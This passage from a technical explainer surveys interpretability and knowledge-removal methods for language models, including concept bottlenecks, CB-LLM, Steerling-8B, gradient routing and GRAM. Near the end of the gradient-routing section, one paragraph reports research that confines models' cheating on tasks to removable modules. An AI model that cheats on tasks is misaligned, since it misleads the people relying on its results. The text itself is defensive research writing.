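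Koh and colleagues also worked out a case in which a bottleneck provably helps. The input has *d* numbers, the *k* concepts are noisy linear functions of the input, and the answer is a noisy linear function of the concepts. With enough training data, the avoidable error of an independently trained bottleneck, divided by that of an ordinary linear model, is at most

((*k*/*d*)*σ*²ᵧ + *σ*²꜀) / (*σ*²ᵧ + *σ*²꜀),

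where *σ*²ᵧ is the variance of the noise in the answer and *σ*²꜀ that of the noise in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and ten times as much noise in the answer as in the concepts, the ratio is 0.1. The result assumes that the answer depends on the input only through the listed concepts, so it describes tasks like the knee grades much better than it describes language.

#### Correcting a concept

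On the knee task, replacing two of the ten predicted signs with their true values reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When Koh and colleagues replaced all ten, independent training gave the lowest error, because its *f* had learned from true values. Without corrections, independent training did slightly worse than the other two methods.

Joint training can make corrections ineffective. In a knee model with a very small *λ*, inserting the *true* concepts slightly increased the error, because the bottleneck units no longer matched their named concepts and *f* had learned to use whatever information they carried instead. Some of the accuracy that joint training recovers may therefore come from *leakage*, in which a unit carries information beyond its named concept. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in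 which independent training keeps concepts closest to their human meanings but tends to give worse predictions, and sequential training is a compromise.

The bird concepts are also less local than their names suggest. Because the labels for individual photographs were noisy, Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled black-winged, even in a photograph that hid its wings. A unit trained on such labels can predict them well by identifying the species instead of detecting the attribute in the photograph. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), a bottleneck trained on the species-level labels agreed with them 94.6% of the time, but with the labels for individual photographs only 81.1% of the time. Mistakes in the individual labels may explain part of the drop.

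### What an incomplete list leaves out

Suppose a language model's bottleneck has one on-off unit for "Australia" and one for "cities". The prompts "The capital of Australia is" and "The largest city in Australia is" switch on both units, so the model must make the same prediction for both prompts. If the prompts are equally common, the model minimizes its average loss by giving Canberra and Sydney a probability of 50% each, for a loss of 0.69 nats per prediction. An ordinary model that has learned both answers would have a loss close to zero.

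Adding a unit for "capital cities" fixes the problem for this pair of prompts, but a language model must make a huge number of similar distinctions. Some involve concepts too rare for anyone to list, and others may have no name. More training data does not help, because the missing information never reaches the final layer.

The usual remedy is a *side channel*, a set of units without assigned concepts that also feed into the prediction. In the example, an unnamed unit could learn to distinguish capitals from largest cities, and the loss would fall back to nearly zero. Koh and colleagues pointed out that nothing prevents the side channel from also representing Australia. Switching off the "Australia" unit may then change very little, because the prediction can rely on the copy. They suggested penalizing the side channel for carrying the listed concepts, and later language models use versions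 of this idea.

### CB-LLM

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes CB-LLM, a method for building bottlenecks into pretrained language models. One version classifies text and another generates it.

#### Classifying texts

For classification, Sun and colleagues avoided human labels by asking ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class. Negative restaurant reviews, for example, might get the concept "overpriced". This produced 208 to 476 concepts per dataset. A separate model turned each concept and each text into a list of numbers, and the similarity of the two lists was the concept's score for that text. They trained one unit per concept to match its scores, then trained a linear layer to predict the class from the units, with a penalty that kept most of the layer's weights at or near zero.

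Before training, they also corrected the scores by setting a concept's score to zero if it came from a different class than the text's correct label. The table compares the results with those of RoBERTa, a standard language model, fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Bottleneck, raw scores | Bottleneck, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
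| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| AG News (news topics) | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

With corrected scores, the average gap from the ordinary model is 0.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for raw scores. But the correction uses the answer the model is supposed to predict. If a customer calls a restaurant overpriced but gives it a positive review, the corrected score for "overpriced" is zero. The unit therefore learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review", which predicts the class better but detects the concept less accurately. The raw scores probably give a better estimate of how much predictive performance is lost by using the concepts as named, although some of that gap comes from poor automatic labels.

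The units still had recognizable effects. When Sun and colleagues switched off the "overpriced" unit, the predicted sentiment of 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of these reviews as describing something overpriced.

#### Writing texts

Generating text requires far more information than choosing among a few classes, so Sun and colleagues added a side channel, a layer of unnamed units parallel to the layer of concept units. They started from Llama 3 8B, an open language model, and fed its final hidden state into both layers. A linear layer then used the outputs of both to compute a score for every possible next token. The concepts were the classes of each dataset, such as world, sports, business and technology for AG News.

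To keep these concepts out of the side channel, Sun and colleagues trained a small linear classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed units, while training those units to make the classifier give every concept the same probability. The classifier can detect only linear traces of a concept, but the extra training still made a large difference. To test it, they set one concept unit to 100 and the others to zero, generated text, and checked whether the text belonged to the chosen class. The success rate on AG News was 85% with the extra training and 52% without it. On DBpedia, which has 14 classes, the rates were 76% and 21%. Without the extra training, the model had mostly learned to generate text without relying on its concept units.

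The effect on predictive performance is less clear. Sun and colleagues used the original Llama 3 to measure the perplexity of text generated by each model, and described the results as similar. On Yelp, however, perplexity was 13.0 for CB-LLM and 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned model, a difference of 0.68 nats per token. CB-LLM's perplexity was also higher on SST2 and AG News, and slightly lower on DBpedia. This measure shows how predictable a model's own text is to another model, not how well the model predicts text written by people. The experiments therefore do not establish how much the bottleneck reduces predictive performance, but they do not support the claim that it causes no reduction.

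### Steerling-8B

CB-LLM adds a handful of concepts to an existing model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Guide Labs, June 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model trained from scratch with more than 33,000 concepts. Guide Labs sells such models. Steerling-8B has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a *diffusion* language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens and can produce several at once, but the same concept layer also works in models that predict one token at a time.

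#### Making the list

No existing list of concepts was broad enough to cover a whole training corpus, so Guide Labs built one automatically:

1. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 to 256 tokens, and had a language model tag each chunk with its topics, purpose and style. This gave about 14 million different tags.
2. They grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 that a language model judged incoherent, and had it name the rest. Merging near-duplicates left a list of about 33,600 concepts, such as "Fire behavior and resistance".
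3. They added just over 100 labels for tone, references to demographic groups, and topics relevant to alignment, for a total of 33,732. A smaller model then labelled all 11 billion chunks of the training corpus.

To check the names, Guide Labs showed people the words most strongly associated with a concept and asked how well different names fitted them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts at most 2.72. The automatic names are therefore reasonable, but this comparison covered only 34 concepts. In an earlier step, people had to name the concept from the words alone, and they rated the words as forming a recognizable concept in only 55% of their responses.

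The labels on individual chunks are noisier, which probably limits how precise the concept units trained on them can be. A language model rated the labels' relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 meant that the concept was at least minimally present.

#### Splitting the hidden state

In an ordinary transformer, the final hidden state *h* goes straight to the output layer, which computes a score for each token. Steerling-8B first rewrites *h* as a sum of three parts:

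*h* = named part + unnamed part + remainder.

A small network takes *h* as input and gives each named concept an activation between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a learned vector of 4,096 numbers, the same length as *h*. The named part is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its concept's activation. The unnamed part works the same way, with 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels. In the final model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can contribute at a time. The remainder is what is left of *h* after subtracting both parts.

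The output layer has a vector for every token, and a token's score is the dot product of its vector with *h* (the sum of the products of matching entries). Because the dot product is linear, the score is exactly the sum of one contribution from each concept and one from the remainder.

Suppose that *h* has only two entries, (2, 2.5), and the model is choosing between "risk" and "profit" in an answer about investing. The token vectors are (1, 2) for "risk" and (2, 0) for "profit". The concept "investing" has the vector (2, 0) and an activation of 0.9, so it contributes 0.9 × (2, 0) = (1.8, 0) to the hidden state. The contributions in the other rows are calculated the same way.

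| Part of *h* | Activation × vector | Added to "risk" | Added to "profit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investing | 0.9 × (2, 0) = (1.8, 0) | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Danger | 0.8 × (−0.5, 2) = (−0.4, 1.6) | 2.8 | −0.8 |
| An unnamed concept | 0.6 × (0.5, 1) = (0.3, 0.6) | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Remainder | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Total | (2, 2.5) | 7.0 | 4.0 |

"Risk" leads by 3 points, which makes it about 20 times as likely as "profit". The lead comes from "danger", since "investing" by itself favours "profit". If we set the activation of "danger" to zero and change nothing else, "risk" scores 4.2 and "profit" scores 4.8. We can calculate this without running the model again.

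Real predictions can also draw on concepts that seem unrelated to the topic. When Steerling-8B was asked whether to put all one's savings into one stock, the concepts that contributed most to one passage of its answer were "Risk and Danger" (0.017), "Investing and Capital Markets" (0.011) and "Retail Speculative Trading" (0.0094), followed closely by "Small Number Representations" (0.0085).

The remainder makes this a much looser constraint than a true bottleneck. Since the three parts always add up to *h*, the output layer receives exactly what it would without any concepts, unless someone intervenes. An earlier version had no remainder, and Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described it in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* as forcing every prediction through the concepts. When Guide Labs later compared the two designs in a smaller model, dropping the remainder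 clearly raised the loss. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, where guessing would give 25%. The list had about 135,000 concepts, most of them unnamed, but it was still incomplete enough to harm the model.

#### The four losses

Guide Labs trained the transformer and the concept layer together by minimizing a weighted sum of four losses.

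The *language-modelling loss* is the usual one for predicting hidden tokens, computed from the rebuilt hidden state.

The *concept loss* compares the named activations with the labels. A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk but not at which token, so the model combines its activations *k*ₜ for all the tokens *t* into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

*P* = 1 − Πₜ(1 − *k*ₜ).

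If a concept has activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 on three tokens, *P* is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.93. One strong activation is enough to make *P* high, so the model can learn to place the concept on the right words. But 150 activations of 0.01 also give a *P* of 0.78, so the loss does not require the model to locate the concept.

The *reconstruction loss* trains the unnamed part to represent what the named part leaves out of *h*. Guide Labs computes what the named part would be if every activation matched its label, subtracts that from *h*, and penalizes the squared difference between the result and the unnamed part. This keeps the unnamed part small. Guide Labs also switches off the unnamed part at random during training to discourage the model from depending on it.

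The *independence loss* penalizes correlations between entries in the named part and entries in the unnamed part. It serves the same purpose as the adversarial classifier in CB-LLM and has a similar limit, because it detects only linear relationships.

#### Feeding in the true concepts

At the start of training, the concept activations are close to random. If the output layer used them, the language-modelling loss would push them towards whatever helped predict tokens, whether or not it matched their names. Guide Labs therefore begins by replacing the predicted activations with the true labels, as independent training does in Koh's bottlenecks. Over the first half of pretraining, Guide Labs lowers the probability of this replacement from 1 to 0.5. It then lowers the probability to zero during a shorter final stage called mid-training, because no labels are available when people use the model.

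The labels have to stay in use for so long because the language-modelling loss by itself does little to make concept vectors match their names. In an experiment with a smaller model, when the probability fell to zero early on, the model's predictions were just as good, but the concepts lost much of their meaning. A language model rated how well the tokens that each concept promoted matched its name, and the average was about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the probability stayed at 0.5.

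#### Steering with a concept's own vector

To make Steerling-8B write about a concept, Guide Labs scales the concept's vector to length 1, multiplies it by a chosen strength, and adds it to the hidden state at every position still to be filled in. They repeat this at each layer from a chosen depth onwards. The vector is already one of the model's parameters, whereas other steering methods have to estimate a suitable vector from a finished model's activations.

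Subtracting a vector to suppress a concept also makes tokens whose vectors point away from the concept more likely, just as removing "danger" raised the score of "profit" in the example. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for publishing, the model gave higher scores to unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They fixed this by lowering only the scores of tokens that the concept promotes.

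A built-in vector did not guarantee good control of a concept. After pretraining, Guide Labs tested 72 random concepts on the model and had a language model score the texts from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality.

| Method | Concept present | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Adding the concept's vector | 1.07 | 0.97 |
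| Adding the vector, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Before mid-training, about a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strong the steering was. Guide Labs attributes this to the absence of added vectors in the model's earlier training. During mid-training, it added vectors and trained the model to activate the matching concept and use words that express it. Both scores improved, but the quality of steered text remained well below that of text the earlier model had produced from a simple prompt.

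#### An ordinary transformer underneath

Steerling-8B is local in its final layer, where each named concept has one activation and one vector, and anyone can calculate what that concept adds to a token's score. Guide Labs argues that giving each concept its own vector avoids superposition, but this is true only of the activations. About 135,000 vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another in 4,096 dimensions, so changing one concept can affect tokens that belong to other concepts, as the publishing example showed.

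The 32 transformer layers below the concept layer are not local. They hold most of the model's parameters (the concept layer holds only 4%), and none of the four losses assigns their units to concepts. Guide Labs states that it does not claim the whole model is understandable. *Concept Layers* (2025) points out that CB-LLM has the same limitation, because its bottleneck is also at the last layer.

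In the investing example, the concept layer can show that "danger" caused the model to output "risk", but not how the model computed that the plan was dangerous. Switching off a concept for explosives would remove its direct effect on the output, but would leave any information about explosives in the layers below.

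## Confining only selected knowledge to known parameters

A developer who wants to delete a model's knowledge of explosives must remove it from every layer, but doesn't need a unit for quotation marks or a list of 33,000 concepts. It would be enough to give a few dangerous or private subjects their own parameters and leave the rest of the network distributed, as in ordinary training. By the capacity argument, reserving a few small parts of the network should reduce predictive accuracy only slightly.

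The obvious alternative is *data filtering*, or removing texts on the subject before training. Researchers treat it as the gold standard for removal, since the model is never trained on the removed texts. But filters miss some texts, and a filtered model has one fixed set of knowledge, so a company that wanted to offer knowledge of virology only to vetted laboratories would have to train two models. If that knowledge were confined to known parameters, the company could train one model and delete those parameters from the public version.

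### Routing gradients

Training adjusts each weight according to its *gradient*, which measures how the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed multiplying some gradients by a mask that depends on the example. Where the mask is zero, that part of the network still helps make the prediction but ideally learns nothing from the example.

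Suppose a network scores a chemical term by adding output *a* of module A to output *b* of module B. Both outputs start at 0, and the correct score is 1. Each output affects the error in the same way, so ordinary training raises both equally and stops at *a* = *b* = 0.5. Deleting module B would then leave half the score. If a mask blocks module A's gradient on chemistry texts, *a* stays at 0 and *b* rises to 1, so deleting module B removes everything the network learned about the term. Module A can still learn from all other texts.

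Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuilds the images. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half, and added a penalty on large values. They then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. It could rebuild the digits 5 to 9, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

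They also trained a language model with 303 million parameters on web text. Whenever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradients in layers 6 to 18 to every entry of the residual stream except one. After training, the token most closely aligned with that entry was "California", and adding a constant to the entry made the model write about California. The entry had therefore taken on a meaning that people chose in advance, but that meaning was broader than the label, since "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" were also among the ten closest tokens.

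#### Damage to the rest of the model

In a small model trained on children's stories, Cloud and colleagues next tried to remove knowledge of any story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They added extra units, routed selected tokens from these stories to those units, deleted the units after training, and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories. Deletion raised the loss on forest stories, but the model also became worse at the other stories, and the more text they had routed, the worse it became.

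Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 700 million parameters, routing 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these units severely damaged the model, raising the loss by 1.69 nats on biology texts relevant to bioweapons and by even more, 1.94 nats, on ordinary web text. The model clearly depended on these units for much more than virology.

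Fine-tuning on web text for 32 steps repaired most of this. The researchers then retrained the model on two of the biology texts to see how easily the knowledge came back. The remaining increase in loss was 0.18 nats for biology and 0.03 for web text. The biology increase was still 0.17 when they excluded the 20 routed tokens, so the effect was not limited to those tokens. But an increase of 0.18 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by only about 17%, so the model's knowledge of biology was far from removed.

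### Absorption

If a filter catches half of the forest stories, the model still learns about forests from the other half. With gradient routing, unlabelled stories also train the whole network, yet whenever some forest stories lacked labels, deleting the extra units removed more knowledge of forests than filtering did.

Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call *absorption*. Training on labelled examples gives the designated part units that are useful for the topic. Those units also activate on unlabelled examples and improve predictions there, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

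The two-module example shows part of the effect. If half of the chemistry texts have labels, *b* rises twice as fast as *a*, because labelled texts change only *b* and unlabelled ones change both outputs equally. Training stops when the sum reaches 1, with *a* = 1/3 and *b* = 2/3, so deleting B removes two thirds of the score. Under filtering, module A would learn by itself from the unlabelled half and reach the full score of 1. Without filtering, if 90% of the texts have labels, A ends up with only 1/11 of the score.

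This works only if the designated part is active on unlabelled texts. DEMix, an earlier method, gives each field its own expert and runs only one expert at a time. Unlabelled forest stories therefore went to the expert for other stories, which learned about forests from them. Unless every forest story had a label, deleting DEMix's forest expert improved predictions of forest stories.

### Selective gradient masking

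Some of the damage from gradient routing may come from Cloud and colleagues' choice to mask gradients at the units' activations. This also cuts off the signal that earlier layers would have received through those units, which distorts what those layers learn. It still lets the weights leading out of the units keep learning from the text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) mask the gradients of the weights instead. Their method, *selective gradient masking*, computes every gradient as usual, then sets those of all weights outside the designated part to zero.

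Training also prepares the network for the deletion by setting the designated weights to zero for some of the texts on other subjects, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. The whole network trains on all remaining texts as usual.

#### Removing biology

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and then removed its knowledge of biology. Wikipedia's topic classifier assigned 3.7% of the tokens to biology. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for the biology articles.

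They compared the result with two filtered models trained for the same number of steps. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives each model's *compute penalty*. A penalty of 5% means an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 5% less compute, and a negative penalty means the ordinary model would need more.

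| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge, leaving about as much as an ordinary model would learn with 1% of the compute. It preserved knowledge of related subjects better than the strict filter, but much worse than the weak filter. On general knowledge, masking was slightly worse than ordinary training (the paper also gives this penalty as 6%), while both filtered models were better because other text replaced the filtered biology in their training.

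Shilov and colleagues argue that masking gives a better trade-off, since its loss on biology was higher than either filter's at any given loss on the other subjects. That comparison includes filtered models at earlier stages of training. A developer choosing among the finished models might still prefer the weak filter, which removed slightly less biology knowledge and did better on everything else.

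The researchers tested whether the knowledge of biology was really gone by fine-tuning each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology articles as well as the ordinary model did.

| Method | Steps to recover biology | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Removal after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
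| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The masked model resisted relearning as strongly as a model never trained on the articles, but probably partly because its general knowledge was weaker. When Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with less-trained filtered models that matched the masked model's general loss, the later stages of relearning looked much like those of the weakly filtered model.

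#### Mislabelled texts

Wikipedia articles outside the biology category also contain some biology, so that experiment included some labelling errors. To control the errors exactly, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network, compared with 100% under filtering. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

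The loss on English was somewhat higher than with filtering. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, it equalled the loss a filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training. This penalty is larger than the 5% for Wikipedia, although Spanish made up a much larger share of the data than biology did.

The researchers looked for absorption directly by measuring gradients with all masks switched off. In the designated weights, Spanish text produced much larger gradients, relative to the size of the weights, than English text. But the two languages produced gradients of similar size in the rest of the network, so gradient size alone does not explain why so little Spanish leaked.

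In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in exploratory experiments and did not find a strong separation. They used routing to confine cheating on tasks to small modules added to finished models. The largest models had 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning (training by reward) and 32 billion in ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers also point out that examples with no sign of cheating train both the module to be kept and the one to be deleted. Useful skills may therefore end up in the deleted module. In many of their tests, other methods did better on the intended task.

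#### Before the deletion

Selective gradient masking is meant to produce two models, one with the designated part and one without it. The settings that removed biology best also kept the full model from learning it well, with a compute penalty on biology of 85% even with the designated part in place. Reserving 64 units per layer for all of biology, and preventing all other weights from learning it, left too little capacity or too little shared learning.

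Shilov and colleagues got a better full model by reserving 256 units and letting biology articles update some of the shared weights. The penalty on biology was 30% before deletion and 88% after. The full model's general knowledge was about as good as an ordinary model's. Looser confinement made the biology knowledge more useful, but more of it remained after deletion.

### One model with several removable fields

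In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) aimed to keep both versions useful. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), gives each feed-forward layer a large core and a small module for each specialized field. The layer adds the core's output to the outputs of whichever modules are switched on.

When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module are both on. The module always learns from the paper, but the rest of the network learns from only some batches, for example half. When the model trains on general text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes also on, so that the core works with or without the modules. After training, the developer chooses which modules to leave on for each user.

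Roland and colleagues measure performance by *compute ratio*, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss as the model being tested. A ratio of 1 means the tested model matches the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 means it matches the ordinary model halfway through training. They first trained 26-million-parameter models on children's stories and gave modules to four of the 48 topics.

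One rival method is to train a model without the specialized texts, freeze it, and then train a small *adapter* for each topic. The adapters use LoRA, a common type that adds narrow matrices to the existing weights.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Five filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
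| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

With a single training run, GRAM nearly matched five separately filtered models. The ratios for removed topics are high even with filtering, probably because most of what helps to predict a story about aliens also helps to predict other stories. DEMix did badly at everything because it has no shared core, so each expert had to learn basic English from its own texts.

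#### The price of isolation

The developer can adjust how often the rest of the network learns from specialized texts. When the rest of the network never learned from them, the compute ratio was 0.90 on general stories, 0.88 on the topics kept and 0.69 on the topics removed. When it always did, the ratios were 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89, and fine-tuning brought the removed topics back to 0.97. Strict isolation reduced performance on everything, including the topics meant to be kept. Sharing the texts avoided most of this loss but let the specialized knowledge spread into the rest of the network. Hinton and colleagues described the same trade-off for local codes, but for single facts rather than whole topics.

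Roland and colleagues usually chose settings between these extremes. They also found that performance on general stories was worse if they never trained the core with modules on, or always did. When they always trained it with modules on, the ratio was only 0.79 after they removed all the modules.

#### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core.

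GRAM and the LoRA adapters both performed about as well as filtering did on general text, on the fields kept and on the fields removed. Each needed the compute of one training run, while filtering needed five. However, GRAM's success on the fields it kept was partly due to extra training on them, because its training sampled specialized texts at three or four times their share of the data.

GRAM worked better than adapters when users needed several fields at once. Turning on all four modules left virology performance unchanged, even though the model had never trained that way, whereas turning on all four adapters made every field worse. If modules combine this well in general, one training run with four modules gives 16 versions of the model.

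GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels from a model with 400 million parameters and kept every module on for the unlabelled texts. The compute ratio for removed fields was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters. GRAM's ratio on general text was slightly lower (0.96 instead of 0.99). They think absorption is responsible for the better removal but have not tested this directly. Real labelling errors may be harder to absorb, because classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text rather than a random half.

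#### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with specialized texts making up about 1% of the data at each size. GRAM stayed close to a filtered model at every size. As the models grew, the compute ratio for removed fields fell, and fine-tuning restored less of the lost performance. Filtering showed the same trend. The researchers suggest that small models improve on virology mostly by learning general English, while larger models gain more from the virology papers. They note, however, that the larger models were still better at the removed fields in absolute terms.

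The results for the largest models are less certain because there was only one run each at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. At 5 billion, GRAM also did suspiciously well on virology when the virology module was on. In the smaller models, gradients from general text diluted the modules' updates, and Roland and colleagues compensated by adding specialized text. They fixed the dilution for the largest model but left the extra text in.

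In a single comparison at 200 million parameters without extra text, the fix raised the compute ratio from 0.75 to 1.11 on the fields kept and from 0.94 to 0.99 on general text. Confining four small, well-labelled fields may therefore hurt performance on everything else only as much as losing about 1% of training compute would, although one run at a modest size is weak evidence for such a precise figure.

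### Labels, overlapping subjects and the rest of the network

In an online discussion of GRAM, a reader asked whether removing knowledge would still help once models can keep learning after training or work out the missing knowledge. Roland and colleagues replied that the same doubt applies to data filtering, and that both methods would still be useful. They argued that someone who supplied a model with a large amount of virology would need extra compute, and that the company running the model could detect the material before the model gave dangerous instructions. Detection by the company does not help with models that anyone can download and run privately.

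Some subjects may also be impossible to separate. A model that understands cells, proteins and infection already has much of what it needs for virology, and removing all of that would make it useless for medicine. The problem appeared on a small scale in the Wikipedia experiment, where even the weak filter imposed a 7% penalty on related subjects. The GRAM experiments also do not show how well modules stay separate after a model learns to follow instructions, or whether a higher loss on virology papers means that the model can no longer help with a dangerous task. Anthropic, the AI company that developed GRAM with AE Studio, has not used it in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

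Another limit is that someone has to choose the fields and label texts for them. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) use each text's source instead of a topic label. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 shared units, which were always on, and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article's title determined a random set of 100 units from the pool, and the rest of the pool was off while the model processed that article.

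Facts that appear in many articles tend to collect in the shared units, while facts found in only one article tend to collect in that article's own set of units, where updates from other texts interfere with them less. Switching off an article's set removed most of the facts unique to it and left facts from other articles largely intact, much like retraining without the article. The model also matched an ordinary transformer on standard language tests.

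Ghosal and colleagues argue that gradient routing is impractical for millions of sources, because each source needs separate parameters, and that it prevents the model from learning across sources. The second criticism applies less to GRAM, whose core also learns from specialized texts. Ghosal and colleagues' own method identifies the set of units that holds an article's knowledge, but nobody could interpret that set. Each unit in the pool belongs to the sets of about 75,000 unrelated articles, so it has no meaning by itself.

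GRAM's modules have clearer meanings, but only when each module is taken as a whole. Training does not encourage a single unit in the virology module to stand for one virus or one protein, and nothing constrains what the 6,400 units in each layer of the 800-million-parameter model's core represent.

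## Finding concepts after training instead

To find out what GRAM's core represents, researchers would have to analyse it after training, as they would any ordinary network. Many interpretability researchers prefer to do this for the whole network. The developer trains the best model possible without constraining where it represents concepts, and researchers then search it for the concepts they care about.

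Finding concepts after training leaves the deployed model unchanged, so it loses no accuracy. The approach also works on existing models, including those too expensive to retrain. Researchers can redo the analysis when they have a better method or a new question, whereas adding a named concept to Steerling-8B would mean labelling data for it and training the model further. If the capacity argument is right, few concepts have their own unit in an ordinary network, so post-hoc methods mostly look for directions.

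### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a concept is present. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, describe two common kinds. For the simpler one, *difference in means*, researchers run the model on texts with and without the concept, record the activations *h* at one layer, and compute a direction:

*w* = (average *h* with the concept) − (average *h* without it).

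The score for a new token is the dot product *h* · *w*.

The two-number code for quotations and French shows how this works. An English quotation had the activations (0.71, 0.71), a French quotation (0, 1.41), other French text (−0.71, 0.71) and other English text (0, 0). If all four are equally common in the examples, the average is (0.35, 1.06) with quotations and (−0.35, 0.35) without them. The difference is (0.71, 0.71), which is exactly the direction for quotations, even though neither unit represents quotations on its own. But if every quotation in the examples were French and every other text English, the difference would be (0, 1.41). That direction mixes the two concepts equally, so the probe would score French text without a quotation as highly as an English quotation.

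A *linear probe* learns *w* instead. It turns the dot product into a probability,

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*h* · *w*)),

and training adjusts *w* to give the correct labels a high probability. With either method, researchers can also try to steer the model by adding a multiple of *w* to its activations.

Training a probe takes little compute, but someone has to name the concept and supply labelled examples. A probe can also succeed by relying on information that the model contains but never uses in its predictions.

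### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It tries to find the model's features by rewriting each list of activations *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

*z* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)  and  *x*′ = *Dz* + *c*.

The matrix *E* and constants *b* determine how active each feature is. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction, so *x*′ is the sum of the directions, weighted by their activations, plus the constants *c*. Training minimizes

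|*x* − *x*′|² + *λ* Σᵢ *z*ᵢ,

averaged over many tokens. Reducing the squared error makes the copy accurate, and the penalty keeps most features at zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 features for a model with 2,304 numbers in its residual stream.

The penalty also affects which features the autoencoder finds. For example, a dictionary might have three directions: (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for quotations and (0.6, 0.8) for French quotations. The autoencoder can reproduce the input (3, 4) exactly with activations of 3 and 4 on the separate features or an activation of 5 on the combined one. With *λ* = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the separate features and 0.5 for the combined one, so training will favor the combined feature even if the model itself handles French and quotations separately.

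It would do slightly better with an activation of 4.95, because the penalty would fall by more than the error would rise. Newer autoencoders avoid this shrinkage by limiting the number of active features instead of their total activation.

After training, a language model usually labels each feature by reading passages that activate it. To steer with a feature, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, follow a common procedure:

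1. They compute the reconstruction *x*′ and save the error, *x* − *x*′.
2. They set the chosen feature's activation to a fixed value and compute a new reconstruction.
3. They add the saved error back and pass the result to the rest of the model.

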